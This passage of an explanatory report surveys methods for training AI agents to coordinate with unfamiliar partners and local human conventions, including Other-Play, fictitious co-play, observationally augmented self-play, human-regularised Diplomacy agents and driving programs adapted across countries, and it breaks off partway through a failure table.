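In the paper's example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1.0 and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the 1.0 levers, but since nothing distinguishes the nine, separately trained agents match one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Under Other-Play, an agent that favours a 1.0 lever gets the same 0.11 average during training, because the relabelling moves its partner's choice to any of the nine with equal probability. But the relabelling can't move the 0.9 lever, because no other lever has the same value. Two agents that choose it always match and score 0.9, so Other-Play learns to pull that lever.

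Hanabi has a symmetry of this kind, since swapping the card colours doesn't change the game. Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to a strong self-play program whose agents averaged 23.97 points with their own training partners and 2.52 with separately trained ones. Other-Play's relabelling raised the score with separately trained partners to 15.32 and hardly changed the score with training partners. Making the agents predict which of their cards were playable, without Other-Play, raised the score with separately trained partners to 17.65, and using both methods raised it to 22.07.

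The researchers also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent, and the Other-Play team scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. The comparison was fair to self-play because the researchers had picked that agent for its high cross-play score.

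Other-Play removes only the conventions that depend on breaking a symmetry. One of the Hanabi agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that stays the same however the colours are swapped. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives a simpler example. Two players choose between two levers twice, and see each other's first choice before making the second. If they match in the first round, they could both repeat their choice or both switch. Either plan is optimal under Other-Play, but an agent that repeats will always choose a different lever from one that switches.

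The designer also has to tell the program what the symmetries are. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) removes this requirement by learning from play which relabellings leave the expected score unchanged. Agents trained this way coordinate better with separately trained agents than those trained by Other-Play with the game's formal symmetries.

### Taking a partner's moves literally

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) addresses the conventions that Other-Play leaves in place. It trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if the partner had made them at random, but to expect sensible moves in future. From a random hint that a card is green, the agent can infer only that the card is green, so it can't learn to read the hint as "play this card".

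In a test game, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. They earn 10 points for a right guess and lose 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. Pairs trained by self-play use the light, but half of them take it to mean "cat" and half "dog", so agents from different pairs score +10 or −10 together. Agents trained with off-belief learning remove the barrier and score 5 with any partner.

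In Hanabi, the method averaged 20.92 points with its own training partner and 20.85 with partners from other runs. With a program that imitates human players, it averaged 13.56, compared with 8.55 for Other-Play. The researchers repeated the training, each time replacing the random player with the agent from the previous round. This lets the agent make simple inferences again, such as assuming that a partner gives useful hints. After four rounds, the score with the human imitator was 16.76.

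### Why neither method can choose a side

Left and right are mirror images in an empty corridor, so under Other-Play the relabelled partner keeps left in half the training encounters and right in the other half. A smooth pass in the passing game scores 1 and a clash scores −1, so the agent averages 0 whether it always keeps left, always keeps right or tosses a coin. The passing game has no equivalent of the lever game's 0.9 lever, a distinct option that would let the agent score higher.

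Off-belief learning does no better, because Hu and colleagues designed it for games in which players take turns. They note that when both players act at once, it is identical to self-play and can end up at either equilibrium. To fix this, they treat the two choices as if they were made one after the other, with the second player unable to see the first choice. In the corridor, the second walker would then assume that the first had chosen at random, see no advantage in either side, and choose at random too.

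Neither method has any information about people in Singapore, so neither can teach an agent which side they keep to. Real corridors have features that break the symmetry, such as a handrail along one wall. An agent trained with Other-Play might treat the handrail as its 0.9 lever and always pass on that side, which would help only if the local people did the same.

The agent can still stop and let the other person choose. Suppose this scores 0.6, because waiting takes time but avoids a clash. In a group where 90% keep left, a robot that keeps left averages 0.8, one that keeps right averages −0.8, and one that waits gets 0.6 without knowing which side the group prefers. But waiting works only if the other party walks on. Two robots with this rule would stand facing each other until something else made one of them move.

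*ConventionPlay* argues that agents often cannot avoid conventions when people are involved, because social norms shape what people do. Even waiting depends on a shared understanding of who gives way. The paper instead proposes training agents to recognise many conventions and coordinate under each one.

### Practising with many partners

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) developed fictitious co-play, a simple way to make an agent rely less on any one convention. They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random seeds, so that the agents could arrive at different conventions. They saved three versions of each agent: untrained, half as good as the finished agent, and finished. They then trained a new agent to do as well as possible on average with all 96 saved versions. These no longer learned, so the new agent had to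 adapt to them.

The researchers tested the fictitious co-play agent in five Overcooked kitchens. In one of them, the two cooks share a ring-shaped path and block each other unless both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise. The 114 participants, all US residents, each played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with agents trained through self-play, in a group of 32 that learned together, or with a behavioural clone of human players. Participants also preferred it to each of the other agents, though only narrowly to the one trained with the human clone.

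The agent's habits help explain the result. In kitchens with two cooking pots, it split its work between them almost evenly, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. It also moved more in most kitchens, which suggests it got stuck behind people less often. Some participants had noticed partners that stood still until the person moved out of the way.

The improvement may not have come from learning many conventions. Strouse and colleagues also trained a version with only the 32 fully trained partners, which had the same variety of seeds but included no beginners. With a clone of human players, deliveries fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game, so practising with clumsy partners contributed more than half of the full method's score. The number of partners mattered less, since 4 agents with their earlier versions already gave 8.4 deliveries, and going from 32 to 128 added almost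 nothing. The gain from practising with beginners fits Gessler and colleagues' finding that most failures in Overcooked come from unfamiliar situations, because an agent that has practised with beginners has seen many odd situations, whether or not it has met many conventions.

A large pool doesn't guarantee a neutral agent either. Suppose 32 partners in the passing game each learned a side by chance, and the new agent has to choose before it can see which way its partner is heading. The pool would be evenly split only about 14% of the time. If 17 partners keep right and 15 keep left, the best policy is to keep right every time, for an average gain of 0.06, so the agent would leave training with a firm convention. Practice with both kinds of partner helps only if the agent can tell them apart in time to respond.

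### Looking for partners who don't get along

Different seeds may lead to the same convention, so other methods encourage variety directly. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) gives the pool a bonus for varied, unpredictable actions. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) penalises certain situations so that partners have to find other ways to coordinate.

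CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), builds a pool of partners with incompatible conventions by rewarding each new partner for scoring well with its own copy and badly with the partners already in the pool. A partner could earn both rewards by sabotaging any game with a stranger, which would teach the final agent nothing useful, so the method includes a safeguard against sabotage. In a 25-person Overcooked study, CoMeDi was the only one of four agents to beat the average of 3.25 that people scored with an expert human partner. Among the situations checked where the right move depended on the convention, the ordinary self-play convention worked in only half, so the agent needed other conventions too.

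A program that counts different movements as diversity would treat two cooks as different partners if they took different routes through a kitchen, even if both only carried onions. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *PopGen* by having a language model describe distinct styles of play and then write a program for each. They tested the resulting agents with scripted partners that none of the methods had used in training. The table gives the average score with the worst of those partners over five training runs. In the meeting game, two agents have to choose the same one of four equally good landmarks.

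| How the agent trained | Meeting game | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Fictitious co-play | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.62 | 2.3 |
| CoMeDi | 1.40 | 11.2 |
| PopGen | 1.41 | 31.2 |

An agent's performance with its worst partner matters to its owner, because the receiving group may consist entirely of people like that partner. In the meeting game, which depends almost purely on convention, fictitious co-play failed completely with at least one partner in every run, while CoMeDi and PopGen did equally well. PopGen's lead in Overcooked is uncertain, since its standard deviation across runs was 44.6, larger than its average.

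### Many kitchens and one partner

All these methods vary the partner. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, varied the kitchen instead. They trained an agent with a copy of itself as its only partner, in randomly generated kitchens drawn from up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ possible layouts. A pair trained in a single kitchen can memorise a joint routine, such as always circling clockwise. That routine is useless when the layout changes, so an agent trained across many kitchens has to learn what the task requires and respond to where its partner is.

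In one of the original kitchens, one ordinary self-play agent learned to circle clockwise and another learned to circle anticlockwise, and the two struggled to work together. The cross-environment agent could work with either. In 100 new kitchens, agents trained in only one kitchen scored zero, including those trained with fictitious co-play.

Eighty people then played with the agents in two of the original kitchens. The cross-environment agent had never trained in either kitchen, but it scored significantly higher with people than fictitious co-play agents that had. It scored lower than E3T, a specialist method that adds random moves to the training partner and learns to predict the partner's actions. But people rated the cross-environment agent as more adaptive, more enjoyable and less frustrating than E3T, and it collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that the agent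 gave way to people even when the people's strategy was poor, which would please them but lower the score.

Training agents in many different kitchens can't remove a convention that works in all of them. "Keep right when you meet someone" is as useful in a hospital as in a warehouse, so a pair trained in a million buildings could still agree on it. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found evidence of such conventions in a game where two agents must both go to the same goal, out of two. Agents trained across many environments coped well when the goals moved, but did worse with partners from other training runs.

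Zhang and colleagues therefore combined variety in environments with variety in partners. They trained a pool of agents across many environments, saved early and late versions of each, as in fictitious co-play, and trained a final agent with the whole pool. When both the goals and the partners were new, this agent scored about twice as much as the cross-environment agent. When Jha and colleagues had earlier combined their method with E3T, the average score in the original kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. Zhang and colleagues also trained their agent to predict what would happen next in the game, which depends partly on the partner's next move. Without this training, its cross-play scores were clearly lower.

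In a study with 73 people, the combined agent scored higher than fictitious co-play, maximum entropy, CoMeDi and cross-environment agents, and people rated it the most adaptive. It had never trained in the study's two kitchens, though the first three of those agents had. The study didn't include E3T, so it's unclear whether the combined agent now outperforms that specialist.

### Do simulated partners cover human conventions?

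Studies with human players are the best evidence that simulated partners can prepare an agent for people's conventions. Agents trained only with simulated partners worked well with people, and better than agents trained with a model that imitated real players. When a task allows only a few conventions, such as moving clockwise or counterclockwise around a ring, a fairly small pool of partners is likely to include them all.

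But a more varied pool of training partners isn't always better. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, compared methods of building a pool in Overcooked. The agent trained with the most behaviourally diverse pool coordinated worse with new partners, and none of the diversity measures they tried was a good indicator of how well an agent would do. So an owner can't judge an agent by its supplier's claim that it trained with thousands of different partners.

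Human play is also hard to reproduce. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared the movements of people in three kitchens with those of programs trained to imitate them, and the programs didn't reproduce everything that people did. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) builds its partners from known limits on human perception and movement. These partners behave roughly like real players but vary less, and the agents trained with them have not yet been tested with people.

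Simulated partners learn only habits that the game rewards or at least allows. Overcooked rewards players for delivering soup, so no number of training runs would produce a cook who politely refuses a plate twice before taking it. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method may produce poor partners if the reward doesn't match how people approach the task. PopGen could in principle add the polite cook, but only if its language model could write the custom accurately. The five older models that Sadr and colleagues tested in English replied wrongly in most scenarios that called for taarof.

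Strouse and colleagues recruited only US residents, and Jha and colleagues accepted only fluent English speakers, which they list as a possible source of bias. These studies show that the agents can work with unfamiliar individuals, but they didn't compare groups with different conventions. Coverage is therefore most believable for movement and division of labour, and least for manners.

### What generality costs

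An agent that can work with anyone usually does a little worse with a given partner than an agent built for that partner. In the lever game, it scores 0.9 instead of 1.0. In Hanabi, an agent that takes hints literally scores about three points lower than a self-play pair that shares a code. When Jha and colleagues trained their agent further in one kitchen, it improved there but did worse in new ones.

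A generalist agent loses points partly because it has to work out what its partner is doing. In *ConventionPlay*'s repeated matching game, a generalist earned 77.5% of the possible score with partners who stuck to one convention, since every wrong guess wasted a round. In the paper's meeting game, where the agent can see its partner moving before either arrives, the generalist earned 98.7%. A generalist therefore loses little when partners reveal their intentions early and a wrong start is easy to correct.

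Whether the robot that scores 0.6 by waiting should instead keep to one side depends on how much its owners know. If they know that 90% of the people at the new site keep to one side, but not which, and believe with probability *r* that it is the left, a robot that keeps left has an expected payoff of 0.8(2*r* − 1). This exceeds 0.6 only when *r* is above 0.875, so owners who are less than about 88% sure should let the robot wait. Knowing which country the site is in may make them that sure, since in all four countries where *ACME* recorded which side people walk on, it was the side they drive on. A few observations of the group itself would be better still, and Tucker and colleagues designed their training method to use such small samples.

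## Retraining on samples of local behaviour

An agent that already knows its job needs very little information to fit in with a new group. The corridor robot can already steer, stop and avoid people, and only needs to learn which side people there keep to. Suppose its owners know that 90% of the people at the new site keep to one side, but don't know which. If they see one person keep left, the chance that left is the local side rises from 50% to 90%. Keeping left then has an expected payoff of 0.64, slightly above the 0.6 for waiting. If a second person also keeps left, the chance rises to nearly 99% and the payoff to 0.78.

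### Observationally augmented self-play

Lerer and Peysakhovich turned this idea into a training method called observationally augmented self-play. The owners first record a small set of situations and what a member of the receiving group did in each. They then train the agent in a simulator with partners that learn alongside it, as in ordinary self-play. Each update moves every policy towards actions that earn more reward and towards the actions the group took in the recorded situations. After training, one agent joins the group.

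Agent *i* tries to maximise

*J*ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) + λ Σ log πᵢ(*a* | *s*).

The first term is the self-play objective, which is agent *i*'s expected reward under its policy πᵢ when the others follow theirs, π₋ᵢ. The second term sums, over the recorded pairs, the logarithm of the policy's probability of taking the observed action *a* in situation *s*. An action with a probability of 1 leaves the sum unchanged, one with a probability of 0.5 lowers it by 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 lowers it by 4.6. The weight λ, which was 1 in the experiments, sets how much imitation counts. The simulated partners are also trained on the recordings, so the agent practises with partners that increasingly behave like the group.

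In the earlier self-play example, two copies that happened to keep right 52% of the time ended up always keeping right. If observations of people keeping left push that figure below 50%, self-play makes the copies always keep left instead. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a related result for a simplified form of training, in games where following a convention gives a higher reward when partners follow it more consistently. Starting from policies that match the observed actions never prevents training from reaching the group's convention if it would have done so anyway, and some observations let training reach it from starting points where it would otherwise have failed.

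Imitation can also create an equilibrium that the real game doesn't have. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and score a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. The only stable outcomes are all A and all B. If the training program forces one agent to choose A, the other four can settle on B, and none of them gains by switching. Reducing λ to zero during training removes this risk, although a fixed λ caused no visible problems in the experiments.

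The first experiment put ten simulated drivers on a grid. They earned 1 point for reaching a destination and lost 5 for hitting one another. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. The researchers then trained a new driver with observations of one group and put it among nine drivers from that group. Twenty observations, two for each driver, were enough for it to learn to drive on the group's side. A behavioural clone trained on the same 20 observations drove badly, because they were far too few to teach it how to reach a destination without crashing.

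In the second experiment's game, a speaker sends one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, so there are 6,840 possible codes. An observer who has seen the symbol for each landmark knows the whole code. Seeing all three takes 5.5 observations on average if the landmarks come up at random. Copying was enough to train a speaker, which only has to match landmarks to symbols, but it failed badly for the listener, which also has to learn how to move. Self-play with a fairly small number of observations produced good listeners.

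The third experiment was a stag hunt on an eight-by-eight grid. A plant was worth 1 point to whoever stepped on it, and the stag was worth 5 to each agent if both stepped on it together. Agents trained by ordinary self-play did not learn to hunt the stag in any run. To create hunters for the new agent to join, the researchers had to change the rewards, making plants worthless and giving 0.1 points for approaching the stag alone. Agents trained under the original rewards often learned to hunt too when they were given a moderate number of observations of these hunters. They scored higher than a pair of self-play agents that had trained together. An agent can therefore learn a better plan from a group's behaviour than it would find by itself.

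All the partners in these experiments were programs. People are less consistent, so an agent joining them would probably need more observations.

Recording situations along with actions can be difficult. A camera shows that a driver slowed down, but not everything the driver was reacting to. Tucker and colleagues therefore added recordings of actions alone to the training data. A second network learns to distinguish the group's actions from the agent's, and the agent learns to produce actions that the network classifies as the group's. In the landmark game, a list of the symbols that the group uses, with no record of what they refer to, would cut the 6,840 possible codes to six. One paired observation would then leave two codes, and a second would leave one. In Tucker and colleagues' tests, agents trained this way performed as well as others that had twice as many paired observations. The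 recorded actions have to be representative, however, because an agent that sees too few of the group's actions learns to use only those.

### When the group has no settled convention

Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that the receiving group is already at a stable equilibrium. A few observations are then enough, because they only have to rule out the other equilibria. If the group is changing its convention, the observations may show one that it will soon abandon. For example, an agent trained on recordings of Swedish drivers from the week before the 1967 switch to driving on the right would have learned to drive on the left.

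A group may also have no single convention. If 55% of the people in a hospital corridor keep left, self-play will still settle firmly on one side, because its simulated partners all learn to agree. The agent would then have a strong habit that suits only slightly more than half the people it meets. Its owners should check how consistent the group is before they retrain the agent. This check takes more observations than the retraining does.

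The simulator's rewards also have to make the group's behaviour worthwhile. In a simulated taxi ride that rewards only a quick and correct payment, a passenger gains nothing from the ritual of taarof. Self-play would train the agent to skip the ritual, and only the imitation term would counteract this. The agent would then learn taarof only by copying, so it would need many more examples.

### Staying close to human play in Diplomacy

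Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players need temporary allies, and one player's order to support another's attack works only if it matches that attack exactly. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to coordinate through their moves.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, where alliances are impossible, it beat top human players with an average score of 78%. In the seven-player game, the researchers placed one agent among six copies of another. Seven equally good players would each average 14.3%. DipNet imitates recorded human games, and SearchBot adds a short search for better moves to networks trained on human games. The last agent in the table started with such networks and then improved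 by self-play.

| Single agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – |
| Self-play from a human start | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% |

DORA did slightly worse than average among SearchBots, but a single SearchBot did far worse among DORAs. Two separately trained versions of DORA also did poorly with each other. A single copy of one version scored 7.5% among six copies of the other, and the reverse arrangement gave 3.2%. The opponents that Bakhtin and colleagues call human-like were programs, so these results only suggest how DORA would do among people.

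Starting from human play helped a great deal, but self-play can still drift away from it. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore held their agent close to human play throughout training. It maximises

*u*(π) − λ *D*(π ‖ τ),

where *u*(π) is its expected score and τ is a policy that imitates people. *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's probabilities for each move differ from those of τ.

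For a single decision with the other players' behaviour fixed, the best policy gives each move a probability proportional to τ × exp(*Q*/λ), where *Q* is the move's expected score. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, although B's expected score is 0.1 higher. The agent chooses B 11% of the time with λ at 1, 23% with λ at 0.1, and almost always with λ at 0.01. If the two moves are equally good, it chooses them as often as people do, whatever the value of λ. The penalty therefore has most influence when moves have equal expected scores, as they do when the choice between them is an arbitrary convention.

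The researchers varied λ during planning, so that the simulated players ranged from close imitators of people to stronger players. The agent itself played with a low λ. This combination let it expect others to follow human conventions without itself copying all their mistakes.

Two versions of the agent, both called Diplodocus, played 200 games of Diplomacy with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games. This is much better evidence than a match against imitators. However, the agent needed a collection of recorded human games, not just a few observations. Diplomacy is also largely competitive, so a high score doesn't show that people liked having the agent as an ally.

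Researchers still choose λ by trial and error. For Hanabi, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) suggests that too strong a pull towards human data may stop an agent from coping with new situations, while no pull lets it drift away from human conventions.

### Half an hour of human driving

Driving programs can use the same technique with much less data. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) first trained a behavioural clone on a small sample of recorded driving. They then trained a new program by self-play for the equivalent of about 63 years of driving, with a penalty for straying from the clone. The new program gained 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

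The researchers then tested the program on 10,000 recorded traffic scenes that were not in its training data, where all the other road users repeated what they had done in real life. A collision counted as the program's fault if its car caused the contact.

| Human driving used in training | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
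| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Training on thirty minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data made little further difference. A rival program that learned mainly by imitation had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6% after training on 52 days of recordings. With only ten minutes of human data, total collisions rose. Every program trained with human data also left the road about twice as often as the program trained without it.

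Much of the improvement came from slower, more patient driving. Without human data, the program reached its destination in an average of 38 time steps and squeezed through narrow gaps. With the data, it took 64 steps, kept a greater distance and gave way at junctions. Collisions also became less severe. In the severity analysis, the change of speed exceeded 15 miles an hour in 23.3% of at-fault collisions without human data, but in only 2.0% with the data.

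The recorded road users couldn't react, so some drove into the program's car from behind, and none could make room for it. In the 200 hardest scenes, the program still caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time. The training and test recordings also came from the same dataset, so Cornelisse and colleagues didn't move the program from one driving culture to another. Their result does suggest that an owner with a good simulator of the new roads might need only hours of local driving, not months. If even those hours are unavailable, the owner may have to rely on local maps, as in the simulated move from Boston to Singapore in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*.

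### Mirrored roads and 500 hours in America

A developer moving a self-driving car from a country that drives on the right to one that drives on the left can reuse its old recordings by mirroring them. This lets the developer choose the side, using the same left-right symmetry that Other-Play uses to stop an agent from choosing one.

In *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) tested this with two neural networks that predict a steering angle from a camera image. They trained each network on American images, either original or mirrored. They then trained some versions further (fine-tuning) on 30,000 frames from about five hours of motorway driving in Queensland, Australia. The table gives the mean squared error on Australian roads.

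| Training | PilotNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| American images | 343.59 | 359.57 |
| Mirrored American images | 930.03 | 824.27 |
| American images, then Australian | 4.17 | 4.18 |
| Mirrored American images, then Australian | 3.51 | 3.88 |

Taking the square root gives a typical error in degrees. For PilotNet, this error fell from 18.5 degrees to 2.0 after fine-tuning, and to 1.9 when the American images had been mirrored first. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the Australian recordings.

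Mirroring alone made the predictions worse. Mehraban and colleagues attribute this to reversed road signs and other details that look different in a mirror. The predictions were also negatively correlated with the true angles, so the network tended to steer left where the driver had steered right. An error in the sign of the steering angle could also cause this, since mirroring an image turns a left-hand bend into a right-hand one. Anyone who repeats the experiment should check that the sign of the angle is reversed when the image is mirrored.

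These tests are weak evidence of how a car would behave among Australian drivers. A car has to steer left around a left-hand bend in either country. The convention matters more at junctions and roundabouts, which the researchers left out. They also did not use the networks' predictions to drive a car.

The British company Wayve trained its driving system for real cars on 500 hours of American data, collected over eight weeks. It reports that the system then approached its British level of performance in American cities and on highways. According to James (2025), in *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving*, the system learned to turn right at a red light, merge onto freeways and turn left across oncoming traffic. These are the company's own figures, and James's article doesn't define the measure of performance. Five hundred hours is a thousand times the half hour in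 Cornelisse and colleagues' experiment, but Wayve's system had to learn new signs, road layouts and laws from sensor data, as well as the habits of American drivers.

Wayve says that later moves took less adaptation. In Germany, the system's early performance was three times its level in the first American tests. In Japan, performance doubled within a month with only 1% locally collected data, according to EVMagz. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports driving in 90 cities in 90 days with a single model and no fine-tuning for any region, under human supervision throughout. OTPP, a Canadian pension fund that has invested in Wayve, says the total is more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan. Nissan plans to sell cars in Japan with a driver-assistance system that uses Wayve's software by the 2027 financial year.

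Wayve had not fine-tuned the system for the 90 cities, but 86% of them had already contributed some data. Its training included driving in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, which cover both left-hand and right-hand traffic. The system had probably learned several countries' conventions before it arrived and had to recognise which applied. Wayve also reports that training on British, American and German data together worked better in each country than training on local data alone.

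### Learning how generous a group is

Some differences between groups are a matter of degree rather than a choice between a few equilibria. For example, an agent may need to learn how willing people in a group are to help a stranger. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tried this with 190 White and 110 Latino adults in the United States.

Participants played a version of Overcooked in which two cooks have separate kitchens and one has to walk much further for onions. The other can pass some across a counter, but then has less time to make soup. In the first round, Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants gave away 0.14.

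The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain people's behaviour. The program estimates the reward for each feature of the game, such as an onion in one's own pot or in the other cook's hands. It trains an agent to maximise those rewards, compares the agent's behaviour with that of the participants, and adjusts its estimates until the two are similar. The training data were 2,958 short recordings, each running from when a player picked up an onion to when they put it down. With rewards scaled so that an onion in the agent's own pot counted as 1, an onion in the other cook's hands counted as 0.27 for the agent trained on Latino participants and 0.08 for the one trained on White participants.

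In the next task, both agents received a larger income than another agent and could either keep what they had or donate one unit at a time. The agent trained on Latino participants donated more often.

The setup nearly guaranteed that result. The researchers matched by hand an onion held by the other cook to money in the other agent's account, and copied the two values across. An agent with the higher value then had more reason to donate. No people played the donation game, so nobody knows whether the two groups would have differed in the same way. A habit learned in one task may not be a general value. Oliveira and colleagues point to an experiment with the Maasai of East Africa, who behaved differently in a trust game when the instructions presented it as a local form of gift-giving.

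The difference between the groups may not be purely cultural either. Women made up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino ones, and the researchers note that gender and political leaning also influenced behaviour. The spread within each group was more than twice the gap between the averages, and the gap was statistically significant only in the first round. Participants who received help in the second round became much more generous in the third, while those who received none hardly changed. An agent fixed at its group's first-round average would therefore misjudge many individuals, and that average would soon be out of date for the group as well.

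Rajesh Rao, the study's senior author, suggested in the University of Washington's announcement that a company could fine-tune a model to a culture's values before deploying it in that culture. The study supports only the narrower claim that a program can recover a group's average behaviour in a simple game from a few thousand examples.

### What copying should leave out

Recordings of a group contain its bad habits along with its conventions. Oliveira and colleagues warn that an agent trained on them could pick up stereotypes and discrimination, and suggest filtering both its training data and its actions.

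A reasonable way to sort habits is to ask who would be worse off if the agent alone dropped them. Suppose the drivers in a city keep left, follow one another too closely and look at their phones. Others rely on them to keep left, so the agent has to copy that. Nobody relies on the other two habits, and copying them would only make the agent more dangerous. Discrimination is harder to sort, because the people who benefit from it may well object when the agent stops. Their objection isn't a good reason to continue, so the owners have to judge whether a habit is fair as well as whether people depend on it.

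A penalty may not be enough to remove a bad habit. Suppose people take a forbidden action 20% of the time and the designer makes it worth 1 point less than the alternative. Under the Diplomacy formula with λ at 0.5, the agent still takes it about 3% of the time. If the action must never happen, the designer has to block it.

Deleting recordings of unwanted behaviour can leave an agent with too few examples of how to handle a situation. Suppose a reception robot is trained on recordings of staff who often serve men before women who arrived first. If its owners delete those recordings, the robot may learn an arbitrary way of handling a queue. It would be safer to give the robot an explicit rule, such as serving people in order of arrival.

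Owners can also inspect what the agent has learned. Oliveira and colleagues' method makes this easier because it attaches a value to each feature of the task, but it can only reveal biases that the features describe. Their features covered positions, directions and onions, but not who the other cook was. An agent trained with these features therefore couldn't learn to help some people more than others, and an auditor couldn't use them to find out whether the participants did.

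Tucker and colleagues question whether full conformity is desirable, since a team whose members work differently may do better than a uniform one. Their method also trains a second network to recognise behaviour that doesn't match the group's, and they warn that someone could keep this network after training and use it to single out people who don't behave like the majority.

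## Using maps and written rules when local behaviour is not available

An agent sometimes has to start work before anyone can record the people it will meet. A hospital may not allow filming, or a car maker may have no vehicles yet in the city it plans to enter. The agent's owners may still have a lane map, a driver's handbook or a guide to local etiquette. Such documents can replace recordings only if they contain the convention the agent needs.

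### Retraining on Singapore's lane map

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* introduces NOMAD, a method that adapts a driving program to a new city by letting it practise on a map of the city's lanes. Wayve's system, by contrast, learned from driving recorded in several countries.

The main test moved a program from Boston to Singapore in simulation. The researchers first trained a behavioural clone on 3,200 nine-second scenes of Boston traffic. They then placed simulated cars on Singapore's lane map, each facing the way traffic runs in its lane, and gave each moving car a goal further along the lanes. Copies of the clone practised reaching these goals for a billion steps. The retrained policy π maximises

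*J*(π) − λ *D*(π₀ ‖ π).

*J* is the self-play objective, π₀ is the Boston clone, and *D* is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here averaged over the steps of a journey. Its weight λ is 0.08. A car receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road.

The Diplomacy agents had a similar penalty, but with the two policies in the opposite order. NOMAD's penalty becomes large when the new policy almost stops doing something that the clone often did. Suppose the clone keeps right 98% of the time, but in Singapore keeping left has a reward of 1 and keeping right has a reward of −0.75. If *J* is the expected reward for this single choice, the best policy keeps left about 96% of the time when λ is 0.08, but only about 45% of the time when λ is 1. The researchers found the same trade-off in their simulator, where a heavier penalty made the driving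 more human-like but fewer cars reached their goals.

The table shows how the programs did in Singapore. The realism score measures how closely the simulated cars' movements, including their speeds and distances from other cars, match those of recorded Singapore drivers.

| Program | Reached its goal | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Boston clone, unchanged | 42.3% | 0.680 |
| Clone of 3,200 Singapore scenes | 55.5% | 0.701 |
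| NOMAD | 87.3–94.3% | 0.757–0.770 |

NOMAD's figures are ranges because the researchers saved the program at many points in training, and the versions that reached their goals most often were slightly less realistic. The penalty for straying from the clone was useful, since a program that learned on the Singapore map from scratch, without a clone, reached its goal about 99% of the time but levelled off at a realism of around 0.65 to 0.70. Adding the 3,200 recorded Singapore scenes to the training improved on NOMAD only modestly.

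The move caused less of the problem than these results suggest. The Boston clone reached its goal only 55.8% of the time in Boston, and its success rate was about 14 percentage points lower in Singapore. NOMAD raised the Singapore rate by 45 to 52 points, so much of the gain must have come from practice that made up for weaknesses the clone already had in Boston. The local map still mattered, because a clone that practised on Boston's roads improved much less in Singapore.

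NOMAD also used a little information from local traffic. The researchers estimated traffic density from the Singapore recordings. Their map had no speed limits, so they used the highest starting speed recorded in each area. An owner without recordings could get traffic density and speed limits from public sources. The results hardly changed when the density estimate was moderately wrong.

### Staying on the road and keeping to the correct side

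The researchers sorted the failed journeys by what went wrong. The table gives each kind of failure as a percentage of all journeys.

| What went wrong | Boston clone in Singapore | NOMAD in Singapore | Singapore clone in Boston | NOMAD in Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the road | 33.3 | 0.6 | 18.8 | 1.3 |
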